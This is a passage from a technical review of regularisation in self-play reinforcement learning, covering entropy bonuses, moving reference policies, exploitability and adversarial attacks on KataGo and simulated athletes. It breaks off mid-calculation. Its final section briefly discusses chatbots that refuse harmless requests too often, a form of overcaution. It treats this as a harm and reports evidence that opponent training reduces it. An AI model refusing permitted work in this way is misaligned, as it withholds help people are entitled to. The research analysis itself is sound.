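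The ranking of the algorithms is less certain than the number of runs might suggest. Four of the five games are similar, and the comparison included only one algorithm from each family of older methods, although dozens of variants exist. Preliminary tests also suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving after 10 million steps, so the slower ones might have caught up.

### How large the entropy bonus should be

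Averaged over the three policy-gradient methods and all five games, exploitability was lowest with entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven widely used software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that these low defaults may explain why PPO did badly in earlier comparisons. Researchers may have used settings that suit single-agent problems and then concluded that PPO couldn't handle hidden information.

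The sweep multiplied a default entropy coefficient of 0.05 by a random power of two between one eighth and eight, so the only values tested were 0.00625, 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. This range includes the highest library default but not zero, so the measurements show the effect of weakening the bonus but not of removing it. It would be surprising if zero worked well, because plain self-play tends to cycle. According to a note on the settings, entropy bonuses had led to much better policies, but the note gives no figures.

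Seven other PPO settings, including the learning rate, varied at the same time, but the researchers drew each setting independently. There were 750 combinations across the three methods and five games, or about 107 for each coefficient, so differences in the other settings should mostly average out. Results for a single method in a single game are much less reliable because they rest on only about seven combinations per coefficient.

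The average also includes many poor combinations. The convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent allows larger steps at higher temperatures, so a strong bonus may partly make up for a learning rate that is too high. A developer with a good learning rate might then do best with a smaller bonus than the average suggests.

The coefficients are also hard to carry over to other programs. The PPO implementation divides the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation before it adds the bonus. If that standard deviation is 0.5, a coefficient of 0.05 corresponds to a temperature of 0.025 in units of reward. The bonus also stayed constant throughout each run, so the best coefficient was a compromise between damping the cycles and keeping the end point close to the equilibrium. A program that lowers the bonus during training could start with a higher coefficient.

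For a developer who trains PPO by self-play in a game with hidden information, the library's default entropy coefficient is probably too low, and larger values are worth testing.

### A game that needs no randomness

The average includes one game, 3x3 Dark Hex, in which the best policy can be deterministic. The first player can always win by following a fixed list of cells to try in each situation. Rudolph and colleagues checked this strategy against a player who moves uniformly at random. Such a player could make any possible series of replies, so a strategy that never loses to it can't lose to anyone.

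The second player is lost whatever it does, so all the exploitability comes from the first player. If p is the probability that the first player loses to its worst-case opponent, its expected return is 1 − 2p, and the exploitability is

[1 − (1 − 2p)]/2 = p.

In Dark Hex, an entropy bonus can help the network find the winning strategy, but the final policy doesn't need to be unpredictable. If the bonus remains, it rewards the first player for keeping some probability on losing moves. PSRO did badly in the other board games but found an equilibrium of Dark Hex in some runs. This fits the idea that the other games are hard because they require mixed strategies, although PSRO also failed in many Dark Hex runs.

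The winning strategy doesn't carry over to the abrupt version, where a player who tries an occupied cell loses a turn and the first player's value is only 0.384. Rudolph and colleagues also suspect that no winning strategy exists on a 4x4 board.

### Removing the entropy term in board games

Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) set the entropy term to zero in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, KLENT, uses the update of magnetic mirror descent with a uniform magnet. In KLENT, α is the weight on entropy, and β, the inverse of the step size, is the weight on the KL penalty for leaving the current policy.

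Entropy collapses when α is zero because repeated updates favour the better action without limit. Suppose one action is always worth 0.1 more than another, and both start equally likely. With β = 0.1 and no entropy term, each update multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(0.1/β), or e, so after ten updates the better action is about 22,000 times as likely. With α = 0.03, the ratio never exceeds exp(0.1/α), or about 28. These values of α and β are the ones used in the experiments.

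In a small one-shot game with β = 1, Ota and colleagues found that the policies converged at α = 0.5 but oscillated at α = 0.3. A regulariser can therefore be too weak to stop policies from oscillating.

They then trained KLENT on Animal Shogi (a small relative of Japanese chess), Gardner Chess (chess on a five-by-five board), 9x9 Go, Hex and Othello, removing or replacing one part at a time. Without the entropy term, performance fell significantly in all five games. In Animal Shogi, the win rate rose to 75% and then declined, while the policy's entropy dropped almost to zero. Removing the KL penalty also lowered performance, and in 9x9 Go it made the policy change more abruptly between updates. They also replaced the λ-return, a training target that blends short-term and long-term estimates of the outcome, with targets that used only one or the other. This lowered performance most in 9x9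 Go and Hex.

None of these five games has hidden information or simultaneous moves, so each has a deterministic optimal policy. The entropy term therefore can't have helped by leading KLENT to a mixture of moves that optimal play required. Ota and colleagues suggest that the term kept the program exploring, which is consistent with the decline in Animal Shogi. They measured win rates against fixed, previously trained opponents. These win rates are weak evidence about the worst case, since even Go programs with very high win rates have lost to opponents trained to beat them.

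### Removing the entropy bonus in Big 2

Big 2 is a card game in which four players, each with a hidden hand, race to get rid of their cards. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) first trained a policy using PPO without an entropy bonus. Its entropy fell steadily during training, and it often ended up giving its most likely action a probability above 90%, even at uncertain moments such as the opening play. Patwa then trained two more policies with entropy bonuses. The table shows how often each policy won against three copies of the same opponent. A player as good as its opponents would win 25% of games.

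| Entropy coefficient | Random opponents | Greedy opponents | Smart opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.4% | 58.2% | 37.1% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| 0.10 | 87.0% | 60.3% | 39.7% |

The greedy opponents always play their weakest legal combination, while the smart ones follow more careful rules. A coefficient of 0.05 gave the best results against all three. Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so the standard error of the difference between 37.1% and 43.5% is about 2.2 percentage points. The gain is probably not due to chance in the deal, but it could be due to a lucky training run, because these results, like most of the others, come from a single run per setting.

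The three opponents in the table follow fixed rules and never learn a player's habits, so they can't punish predictable play. The results therefore don't measure exploitability, which in any case carries no guarantee with four players. Patwa suggests that randomness helps in such games partly because it makes a player less predictable. This may be true against people, but it can't explain these results. The bonus more probably helped PPO learn better moves during training.

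### Replacing the uniform reference

An entropy bonus pulls the policy towards every legal action, including useless ones. This does little harm when most actions are reasonable, but in many games nearly all action sequences are bad. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pulling the policy towards a reference that follows it would work better, and measured exploitability exactly.

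The method adds a penalty, KL(reference‖policy), to PPO. The reference is a second network whose parameters are a slow exponential moving average of the policy's. When the policy learns to avoid a bad action, the action's probability under the reference gradually falls too. If the policy cycles between several good actions, the reference tends to keep some probability on all of them. The penalty becomes large when the policy abandons an action that still has substantial probability under the reference.

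This reference has not been proven to lead to an equilibrium. The researchers tested it on rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, three-card Kuhn poker, and a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, along with two harder versions of each. The "forfeit" version adds an action to every decision, and choosing it gives a worse result than any normal outcome. In the "control" version, the player has to walk across a grid to the square for its chosen action and forfeits if it doesn't arrive in time.

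In control rock-paper-scissors, the player has four steps to reach a square four steps away. At each step, the player can move in one of four directions or stay put, which gives 625 possible sequences, and at most six of them lead to any one square. A player who moves at random therefore forfeits at least 97% of the time, and a strong entropy bonus pulls the policy towards random movement.

The table gives the average exploitability over 24 runs. Both versions of the ordinary bonus could shrink during training, one linearly and the other along a power-law curve that drops quickly and then flattens out.

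| Game | Bonus, linear | Bonus, power law | Moving reference, latest policy | Moving reference, averaged policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Forfeit rock-paper-scissors | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Forfeit Goofspiel | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
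| Forfeit Kuhn poker | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Control rock-paper-scissors | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Control Goofspiel | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Control Kuhn poker | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

The methods did about equally well in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Maidment and colleagues report that in every other game, at least one of the new method's two policies was significantly less exploitable than both alternatives. The largest absolute gaps were in control Goofspiel, where the averaged policy was about a quarter as exploitable as the policy trained with the better bonus.

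Plots of training in control rock-paper-scissors suggest why. While the bonus was strong, the policy kept forfeiting. Once the bonus was weak enough for the policy to reach the squares reliably, it was too weak to make the policy mix its moves, and the policy settled near a single move. The pull towards the moving reference could stay strong throughout because that reference no longer favoured forfeiting.

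The researchers tried the same number of settings for each method, 700 combinations per game, so poor tuning is less likely than usual to explain the older methods' worse results. But the new method could also use a small entropy bonus, with a coefficient of up to 0.1, so the experiment shows the value of adding a moving reference rather than of dropping the bonus. The researchers did not run any method without regularisation.

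These results suggest that raising the entropy coefficient is not always good advice. A larger bonus may help when most actions are sensible, as in the board games that Rudolph and colleagues studied, but it can stop the policy from learning to act at all when nearly every sequence of actions fails.

### Stratego and other large games

Stratego is far too large for exploitability to be calculated exactly, so the evidence comes from matches. In 2022, DeepNash, which used R-NaD's moving reference, won 97.1% of 800 games against the strongest programs on the Gravon platform, according to *Stratego Master*. It also won 84% of its games against Gravon's human experts and reached third place in the rankings. DeepMind (2022), which built DeepNash, presented this ranking as a sign of how hard the program was to exploit. The ranking is weaker evidence than DeepMind suggested, because most opponents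 play their usual game and don't spend months looking for one program's weaknesses.

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe a stronger program, Ataraxos, which cost only a few thousand dollars to train. They credit its learning mainly to matching the strength of regularisation to the size of the updates and lowering both during training.

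Ataraxos reduces its regularisation along a power-law curve. In one version of the formula, the coefficient after a fraction x of training is its starting value times

(1 + Cx)^(−q).

With C = 1,000 and q = 0.5, the power-law bonus falls to 30% of its starting value after 1% of training, 4.5% at the halfway point and 3.2% at the end. Maidment and colleagues say this schedule avoids early entropy collapse while letting the policy converge more closely later. In their own small games, however, policies trained with the power-law bonus had higher average exploitability than those trained with the linear one in six of nine cases.

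Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, had three weeks to study its play between games, and earned extra money for every win or draw. These conditions make the match a better test of exploitability than a ranking, although 20 games give a person little time to find a rare weakness. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

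These results come from the whole program, including the search it runs during play. Before choosing a move, Ataraxos uses a separate network to guess the hidden pieces, simulates what might happen next and adjusts its policy. Its victories show that a program can play strongly with this kind of regularisation, but they don't show how well it would have played with less.

A simpler regulariser, an entropy bonus, was enough in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players fight over a partly hidden map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used the bonus with PPO to train a policy that beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. They tried several hand-written reference policies in place of the bonus and saw no improvement. Training remained stable without the KL penalty towards the previous policy that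 would have turned their method into magnetic mirror descent.

However, they deployed a moving average of the network's parameters, which consistently played better than the latest network. Maidment and colleagues likewise found that the averaged policy was often less exploitable. Averaging may smooth out some of the changes from one update to the next, even when it is not part of the training objective.

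### Choosing between equilibria

When a game has many equilibria, the regulariser affects which one self-play reaches. A uniform reference policy leads to the equilibrium with the most entropy. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) shows that this equilibrium is not the safest.

In Kuhn poker, two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. A player may bet one more chip, and the other must then match it or fold. In equilibrium, the first player can bluff with the jack at any probability from 0 to 1/3, as long as it bets the king three times as often and adjusts the rest of its play to match. Every such policy loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, on average, to the best possible opponent.

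Leal used the reference to steer self-play towards nine different equilibria of this game. Every equilibrium policy guarantees the value of the game, so the worst-case results should be equal. They differed by only 0.00014 chips, which was within the remaining training error.

The choice of reference policy still matters during training. Across five small games, a reference that started at the desired equilibrium and then followed the policy usually led training very close to that equilibrium. Fixed references away from any equilibrium left the policies exploitable, with the two players' losses to best responses totalling between 0.08 and 0.25. These games have at most 12 information states, and Leal calculated every payoff exactly, so steering training towards a chosen equilibrium may be harder with a large network and sampled games.

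The equilibria do produce different results against opponents who make mistakes. Leal found that the first player's winnings against an opponent who folds too often rose steadily with c. The table shows the first player's average result, in chips per hand, against two simple opponents who play their own equilibrium strategy apart from their mistakes.

| Chance of bluffing with the jack | Against the best opponent | Against one who folds to every bet | Against one who always bets the queen after a check |
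|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.056 | −0.056 | 0.111 |
| 0.201 (most entropy) | −0.056 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| 1/3 | −0.056 | 0.111 | −0.056 |

Folding to every bet hurts the opponent only when they hold the king. The first player's bluff with the jack then wins one chip instead of losing two. This deal comes up one time in six, so the first player gains 3c/6, or c/2, per hand. An opponent who always bets the queen after a check loses an extra chip whenever the first player has checked with the king, which happens more often when c is low. The equilibrium with the most entropy is not the best of the three against either opponent.

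## Strong policies that adaptive opponents defeat

When a game is too large to calculate exploitability exactly, researchers freeze a finished policy and train an opponent to beat it, as Littman did with his toy soccer players. This method has exposed serious weaknesses in simulated athletes and in Go programs that play better than any human. Most of the evidence suggests that the opponents win by steering the policy into situations where it never learned to act well. A missing regulariser could also explain the weaknesses, since a policy with too little randomness is easy to predict, but less of the evidence supports this.

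### Predictable play and poor coverage

A footballer who always shoots at the left corner is predictable, and can fix this by mixing corners. A chess player who has never practised endgames has a different weakness, poor coverage. An opponent can beat this player by trading pieces to reach an endgame. Choosing endgame moves more randomly wouldn't help, because the player doesn't know which moves are good.

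The two weaknesses differ in whether the player has a good enough action that it could safely announce in advance. A penalty taker has no such action, because the goalkeeper would dive towards whichever corner was announced. In Go, players alternate turns and nothing is hidden, so an optimal player could publish its reply to every position without any disadvantage. A Go program that loses from a winning position must therefore have chosen a bad move at some point.

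Entropy can still affect coverage, because self-play only visits positions that its own policies lead to. Suppose a trap needs ten unusual moves in a row, and the policy makes each of them with probability 5%. Self-play then reaches the trap about once in 10 trillion games. If extra entropy raised each probability to 20%, self-play would reach it about once in 10 million games. The policy would also make many other unusual moves more often, and would learn little from most of them.

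### Opponents that win by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty shootouts. The victims had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) had found that this method produced more robust policies than always facing the latest version.

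The attacker could play unlimited games against the frozen victim but had no access to the victim's network weights. It trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. The attacker, playing the blocker, learned to collapse into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact. Gleave and colleagues also tested a runner that couldn't see the blocker move, because they held the blocker's position fixed in the runner's observations.

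| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

The runner lost because seeing the attacker's strange posture made it act badly. The attacker didn't win by guessing the runner's next move, since the runner's actions were already partly random and it could almost always have won by ignoring the attacker.

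The runner had also not trained against blockers that moved at random or not at all, but those blockers won less than 1% of games. The attacker had found a rare kind of behaviour that the runner handled badly, and tests with random opponents would have missed it.

In the sumo game, lying down loses immediately, so the attacker knelt in the centre. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the attacker beat two other victims less often than an ordinary opponent did. The attack worked poorly on four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of the numbers the victim observes. The attacker controls 24 of these numbers in the humanoid games and 15 in the four-legged ones. The four-legged body may also be harder to topple.

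Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained against only the attacker lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. A runner retrained against both did better, though the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. New attackers then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first attacker had beaten the original. They had to win differently, by lying in the runner's way and tripping it, so retraining seems to have removed the original weakness but not others.

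Gleave and colleagues set the entropy coefficient to zero for both the attackers and the retrained runners, and didn't test how a victim's entropy affects its vulnerability. More entropy in the victims' original training might therefore have helped. But the test with the runner that couldn't see its opponent suggests that any benefit would have come from more varied practice rather than less predictable play.

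Regularisation can also help the attacker. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) gave attackers an extra reward for reaching new situations or for departing from those they had already explored. In the runner-and-blocker game, their best attacker learned to intercept the runner and succeeded 83.9% of the time. They report that this beat the method of Gleave and colleagues, whose own paper gave a higher figure, 86%, but from the best of five training runs. Late in training, the extra reward could distract the attacker from winning, so they adjusted its weight automatically. In separate tests with altered observations, a defence that stopped one version of their attack sometimes failed against another.

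### The attacks on KataGo

The simulated athletes weren't very good at their sports, so their weaknesses might have reflected a lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search improves on these suggestions by exploring possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of continuations it explores before each move.

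The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It searched for moves using its own network and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones with more search.

The first successful attack worked only when KataGo used little or no search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. The attacker trained with 0.13% of KataGo's computing power and won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. The attack failed completely once a rule stopped KataGo from passing too early.

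Wang and colleagues then trained an attacker against KataGo with this rule in place, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones and then capture it. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Against the original KataGo, without the passing rule, it won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

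Human amateurs could beat the attacker, so its high win rate against KataGo came from exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, not from playing Go well.

### Why poor coverage fits better

KataGo's win estimates support the coverage explanation. In the games it lost, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before KataGo lost the ring. Evaluating a position wrongly is a different problem from choosing too predictably among good moves.

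The attack also worked without a model of the victim's exact choices. The attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, while still using KataGo's network to predict their replies. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo program on a public server without computer help. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. He did this by knowing that KataGo misjudges rings, and he didn't need to predict its next move.

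KataGo's developers then began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker's win rate fell to zero over 50 games against a later version that used only 32 visits. If the main problem had been predictability, practising these positions shouldn't have worked so well.

But training the attacker further against the improved versions, with about half the compute of the original attack, brought its win rate back to 47% at 4,096 visits. The new attack still used a ring, but slightly differently.

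### What the three defences changed

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was the training from attack positions that KataGo's developers had introduced. The second alternated for nine rounds between training a new attacker and retraining KataGo, which played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The third was a new Go program trained with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suspected that the problem came from the program's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from local patterns.

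The table gives results for new attackers. Rows for the same victim differ in both the attacker and the amount of search, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of search.

| Victim | Defence | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Practice from attack positions | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Practice from attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
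| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with positions from both attacks above | 65,536 | 56% |
| Retrained KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Retrained KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack with a 91% win rate used 6% of its victim's training compute. It was the only attack in the table that didn't use a ring. In it, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The attack with an 81% win rate used less than 5% of its victim's compute, while the one with a 42% win rate used 26%.

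These results complicate the coverage explanation. By 2024, KataGo had trained on many ring positions, yet it still lost when attackers changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which people find to be minor differences. The network seems to have learned how to handle particular rings but not a general rule, so reaching more positions in self-play may not be enough.

The transformer result makes the convolutional network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because facing only an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may discourage exploration. But their transformer program also learned by self-play, so the experiment can't separate the effect of self-play from a more general weakness of deep learning.

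Both groups suggest that the regularised self-play used to train DeepNash might be more robust, but neither tested it on Go. The evidence counts against predictability as the cause of the defeats, but a regulariser could still help by changing which positions self-play reaches or by stopping the policy from forgetting old replies.

### Testing a regulariser when nothing is hidden

A direct test trains policies with different regularisers, then trains new opponents to beat each one. Savcı (2026) ran this test in *GARIP*, using four board games without hidden information. All the policies were trained with PPO and played without search. Some also had a KL penalty towards a reference policy, which stayed fixed, was periodically replaced with a copy of the current policy, or followed a running average. The table shows how often the new opponents beat the finished policies, averaged over eight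 training runs, where lower is better.

| Game | No reference | Fixed | Periodic copy | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 76% | 44% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 92% | 67% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 87% | 52% | 43% |
| Hex | 93% | 96% | 89% | 92% |

The fairest comparison is between the policies trained with no reference and with the periodic copy, since both trained against the current version of themselves, while the running-average method also changed the training opponent. In Connect Four and Othello, the moving references made policies much harder to beat. These games don't require random play, so a missing regulariser can evidently make a policy exploitable even where predictability isn't the problem.

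In Animal Shogi, every reference made the policy easier to beat. The policy trained without a reference also won about 59% of games against the running-average policy and 67% against the periodic-copy policy. Ota and colleagues found that removing entropy hurt their program in the same game, but they used a different training method and measured win rates against fixed opponents. Neither result justifies a general rule about regularisation in Animal Shogi.

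Savcı argues that moving references help where ordinary self-play cycles instead of converging. In Animal Shogi without a reference, the new opponents' win rate fell steadily from 52% to 28% as training continued, so self-play seemed to be converging. In Connect Four the win rate stayed high, which could indicate cycling, but could also mean that the policy was learning slowly or seeing too few kinds of position. It stayed high in Hex too, but the references hardly helped there, which Savcı attributes to the game being too hard for this kind of program. Four games are too few to establish whether cycling explains when references help.

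The opponents also trained for only 400 updates, while the policies trained for at least 1,000. The attacks on KataGo suggest that a longer search might find weaknesses that these opponents missed.

Too little variety among training opponents can cause problems even without an attacker. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes a competitive game in which a policy's win rate against a random player rose and then collapsed during self-play, while its self-play win rate showed no sign of the problem. A random player can't exploit predictable moves, so the cause seems to be poor coverage of opponent behaviour in training. Using a random opponent in 20% of episodes prevented the collapse. That training setup also included a small entropy bonus, so the result doesn't show that random opponents would be enough without one.

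### When the partner changes

In cooperative games, a policy can fail because it has learned to work with only one kind of partner. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and share information through a limited number of hints. Agents trained together by self-play can develop a private code for these hints, which a partner from another training run may not understand. Researchers test for this with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs.

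A simpler example shows what entropy might do. Two players meet in a corridor and score 1 if both keep to their left or both to their right, and 0 otherwise. With an entropy bonus at α = 0.2, self-play settles on one side, which each player chooses 99.3% of the time. Two players from the same run succeed 98.6% of the time, but players from runs that settled on opposite sides succeed only 1.4% of the time. Above α = 0.5, the only stable outcome is for both to choose a side at random, which succeeds 50% of the time with any partner.

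If both conventions are equally common, the cross-play average is 50% at either temperature. Higher entropy prevents both the worst and the best pairings. Entropy can help more in Hanabi, because some hints are useful without prior agreement. If training partners are less predictable, an elaborate code becomes less reliable, and agents may rely more on hints with obvious meanings. Whether this improves cross-play depends on how much the agents lose by giving up the more efficient code.

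Training against an adversary is harder in cooperative games. Suppose a player in the corridor can also block it, which lowers each player's score by 1. An adversary trained to lower its partner's score will always block, and the partner learns nothing useful because no reply would help. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage and rules it out by requiring the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner.

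Blocking never meets this condition, but keeping left does, because it is the best reply to someone who keeps left. So an adversary can keep left to punish a partner who always keeps right. In a similar game that Lauffer and colleagues analyse, the only equilibrium under this condition has the partner choose between two actions with equal probability, which guarantees an average payoff of 0.5 against any rational player.

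The researchers enforce the condition by training a second agent, the manipulator, alongside the adversary. The adversary tries only to maximise its reward with the manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its behaviour so that what the adversary learns from it works badly with the victim. It does this by calculating how a change in its behaviour would alter the adversary's next update. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and test the adversary with the victim.

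This creates its own coverage problem, since an adversary that has trained only with the manipulator might do badly with the victim simply because the victim is unfamiliar. The method therefore adds a little training with the partners the adversary will meet in the test, which the researchers call partner-play regularisation. They report that the method avoids self-sabotage and trains more robust policies than earlier methods in several cooperative games. In zero-sum games the condition has no effect, because lowering the victim's reward is the same as raising the adversary's.

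### When actions disappear

An attacker might also remove some of a player's legal actions before the player chooses, which could represent a broken motor or a withdrawn software feature. Kujur (2026) trained such an attacker in *When Actions Disappear*. In an enlarged version of Leduc poker with 5,531 information states, the player lost an average of 0.09 per hand with all its actions available, 0.63 when actions were removed at random, and 3.00 when the attacker chose which to remove.

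The attacker's advantage came largely from choosing the right moments. In standard Leduc poker, Kujur found that the player lost 2.32 per hand to the attacker, compared with 1.03 under random removals in the same number of situations. Under attack, the average result of PPO with an entropy bonus fell from −0.08 to −3.32, and that of a tabular version of neural fictitious self-play fell from −0.01 to −1.58.

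These losses don't measure how brittle the policies were, because even perfect play may score lower after an action is removed. Suppose one player in rock-paper-scissors can no longer choose rock, and the opponent knows this. The player's best remaining policy is to choose paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds. In the worst case, that policy loses a third of a point per round, while a player who still chooses paper and scissors equally often loses half a point. Only the difference, a sixth of a point, comes from failing to adapt.

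Kujur let the players keep training after the removals, but they didn't recover. This may mean that they learned poorly, that little of the loss was avoidable, or both. Players could adapt more in other cases. In a small grid game, always removing the "up" move did no harm because the player found another route, whereas a learned attack reduced its average score from 0.70 to −0.58.

### Comparing the remedies

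An entropy bonus makes a policy spread its choices more widely, which changes the situations it meets in self-play. This directly makes the policy less predictable, but it improves coverage only if the extra random moves happen to lead to useful situations. Regularising towards a moving reference policy can also keep older replies available, which may be why it helped in Connect Four and Othello.

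Training against a population of opponents addresses coverage more directly, because it changes whom the policy practises against, provided the opponents differ in ways that matter. The simulated athletes had practised against many older versions of their opponents, but none that won by lying down. Wang and colleagues recommend population methods such as PSRO as possible defences for Go. PSRO did poorly in the board games that Rudolph and colleagues tested, which is a reason for caution, although most of those games required mixed strategies and Go doesn't.

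Adversarial retraining trains a policy on its known failures. It works well against an opponent that doesn't change, but an adaptive opponent can look for the next weakness. In the nine rounds that Tseng and colleagues ran, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defence, so finding varied attacks using less compute would make this approach more practical. In cyber security too, a learned defence that stops scripted attackers may do worse against attackers that adapt.

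Search at play time can change the chosen move without changing the trained network. It can catch a blunder whose consequences are only a few moves away. But it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it may not help if the network's evaluations don't reflect the danger until one move before a ring is lost. Search worked better when combined with retraining. One new attacker beat the retrained KataGo in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original KataGo had lost 97% of games to the ring attack at 4,096 visits.

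## Why some policies raise alarms or refuse too often

Unlike a Go player, which only has to win, an intrusion detector or a chatbot also has to leave harmless activity alone, because every false alarm or needless refusal does some harm. Training against an opponent can teach a policy how often to act, and a regulariser can help or hinder this. These effects are clear from the arithmetic in small examples. For language models, there is fairly good evidence that training against an opponent reduces needless refusals, but hardly any of it concerns entropy bonuses or KL penalties.

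### An inspection game

Suppose a defender decides each day whether to inspect a system, and an attacker decides whether to attack without knowing the defender's choice. The defender loses 1 for each inspection, which always stops an attack, and loses 10 for each missed attack. The attacker gains 10 from a missed attack, loses 5 if caught, and gets 0 for not attacking.

If attacks have probability x, a defender who skips the inspection loses 10x on average, so inspecting is better when x is above 10%. If the defender inspects with probability p, the attacker's average payoff from attacking is 10 − 15p, which is positive when p is below two thirds. In the only Nash equilibrium, the defender therefore inspects two thirds of the time and the attacker attacks 10% of the time. Nine out of ten inspections then find nothing, so a high rate of false alarms does not by itself show that a policy raises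 alarms too often.

Suppose the defender trains against a fixed attack rate. At 20%, skipping inspection leads to an average daily loss of 2, so the defender learns to inspect every day. At 5%, the average loss from skipping is only 0.5, so the defender learns never to inspect. An attacker who notices this will attack every day, raising the defender's daily loss from 0.5 to 10.

An entropy bonus with α = 1 makes the second defender inspect 38% of the time. This reduces its loss under constant attack to about 6.6, but an attack still earns 4.3 on average, so the attacker has no reason to stop. Raising α wouldn't deter the attacker either, because deterrence requires inspecting two thirds of the time, and a softmax policy never gives the worse of two actions, here inspection, more than half the probability.

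A learning attacker changes what the defender trains on. If both sides learn with an entropy bonus at α = 1, the defender inspects 75% of the time and the attacker attacks 21% of the time at their quantal response equilibrium. The table shows how much each trained defender loses to an attacker who then chooses the best reply.

| Defender's training | Inspects | Attacker's best reply | Daily loss |
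|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks fixed at 5% | 0% | Attack | 10.00 |
| Attacks fixed at 5%, entropy bonus | 38% | Attack | 6.60 |
| Attacks fixed at 20%, entropy bonus | 73% | Refrain | 0.73 |
| Learning attacker, entropy bonus for both | 75% | Refrain | 0.75 |
| Attacks fixed at 20% | 100% | Refrain | 1.00 |

The best fixed policy inspects slightly more than two thirds of the time, which deters the attacker at a daily cost of about 0.67. Inspecting every day is equally safe but costs 50% more. The extra inspections are over-triggering, and the entropy bonus happened to remove most of them for the defender trained at 20%. At temperatures above 1.44, however, the same defender would inspect less than two thirds of the time, and attacking would become worthwhile again.

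This game is not zero-sum, so the equilibrium doesn't give the defender the guarantee described earlier. At exactly two thirds, the attacker is indifferent between attacking and refraining. If it attacks every day, the defender loses 4 per day, compared with 1 in equilibrium.

### Entropy and the base rate

Like the smoke alarm described earlier, a policy with an entropy bonus can raise false alarms. If raising the alarm on a quiet day is 2 units worse than staying silent, a policy with α = 1 still raises it 12% of the time. The bonus pulls the policy towards raising the alarm half the time, which is too often if threats are rare.

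A KL penalty towards a reference that raises the alarm 1% of the time works much better here. The softmax formula multiplies the reference odds by exp(−2), which gives

(0.01/0.99) × 0.135 = 0.0014,

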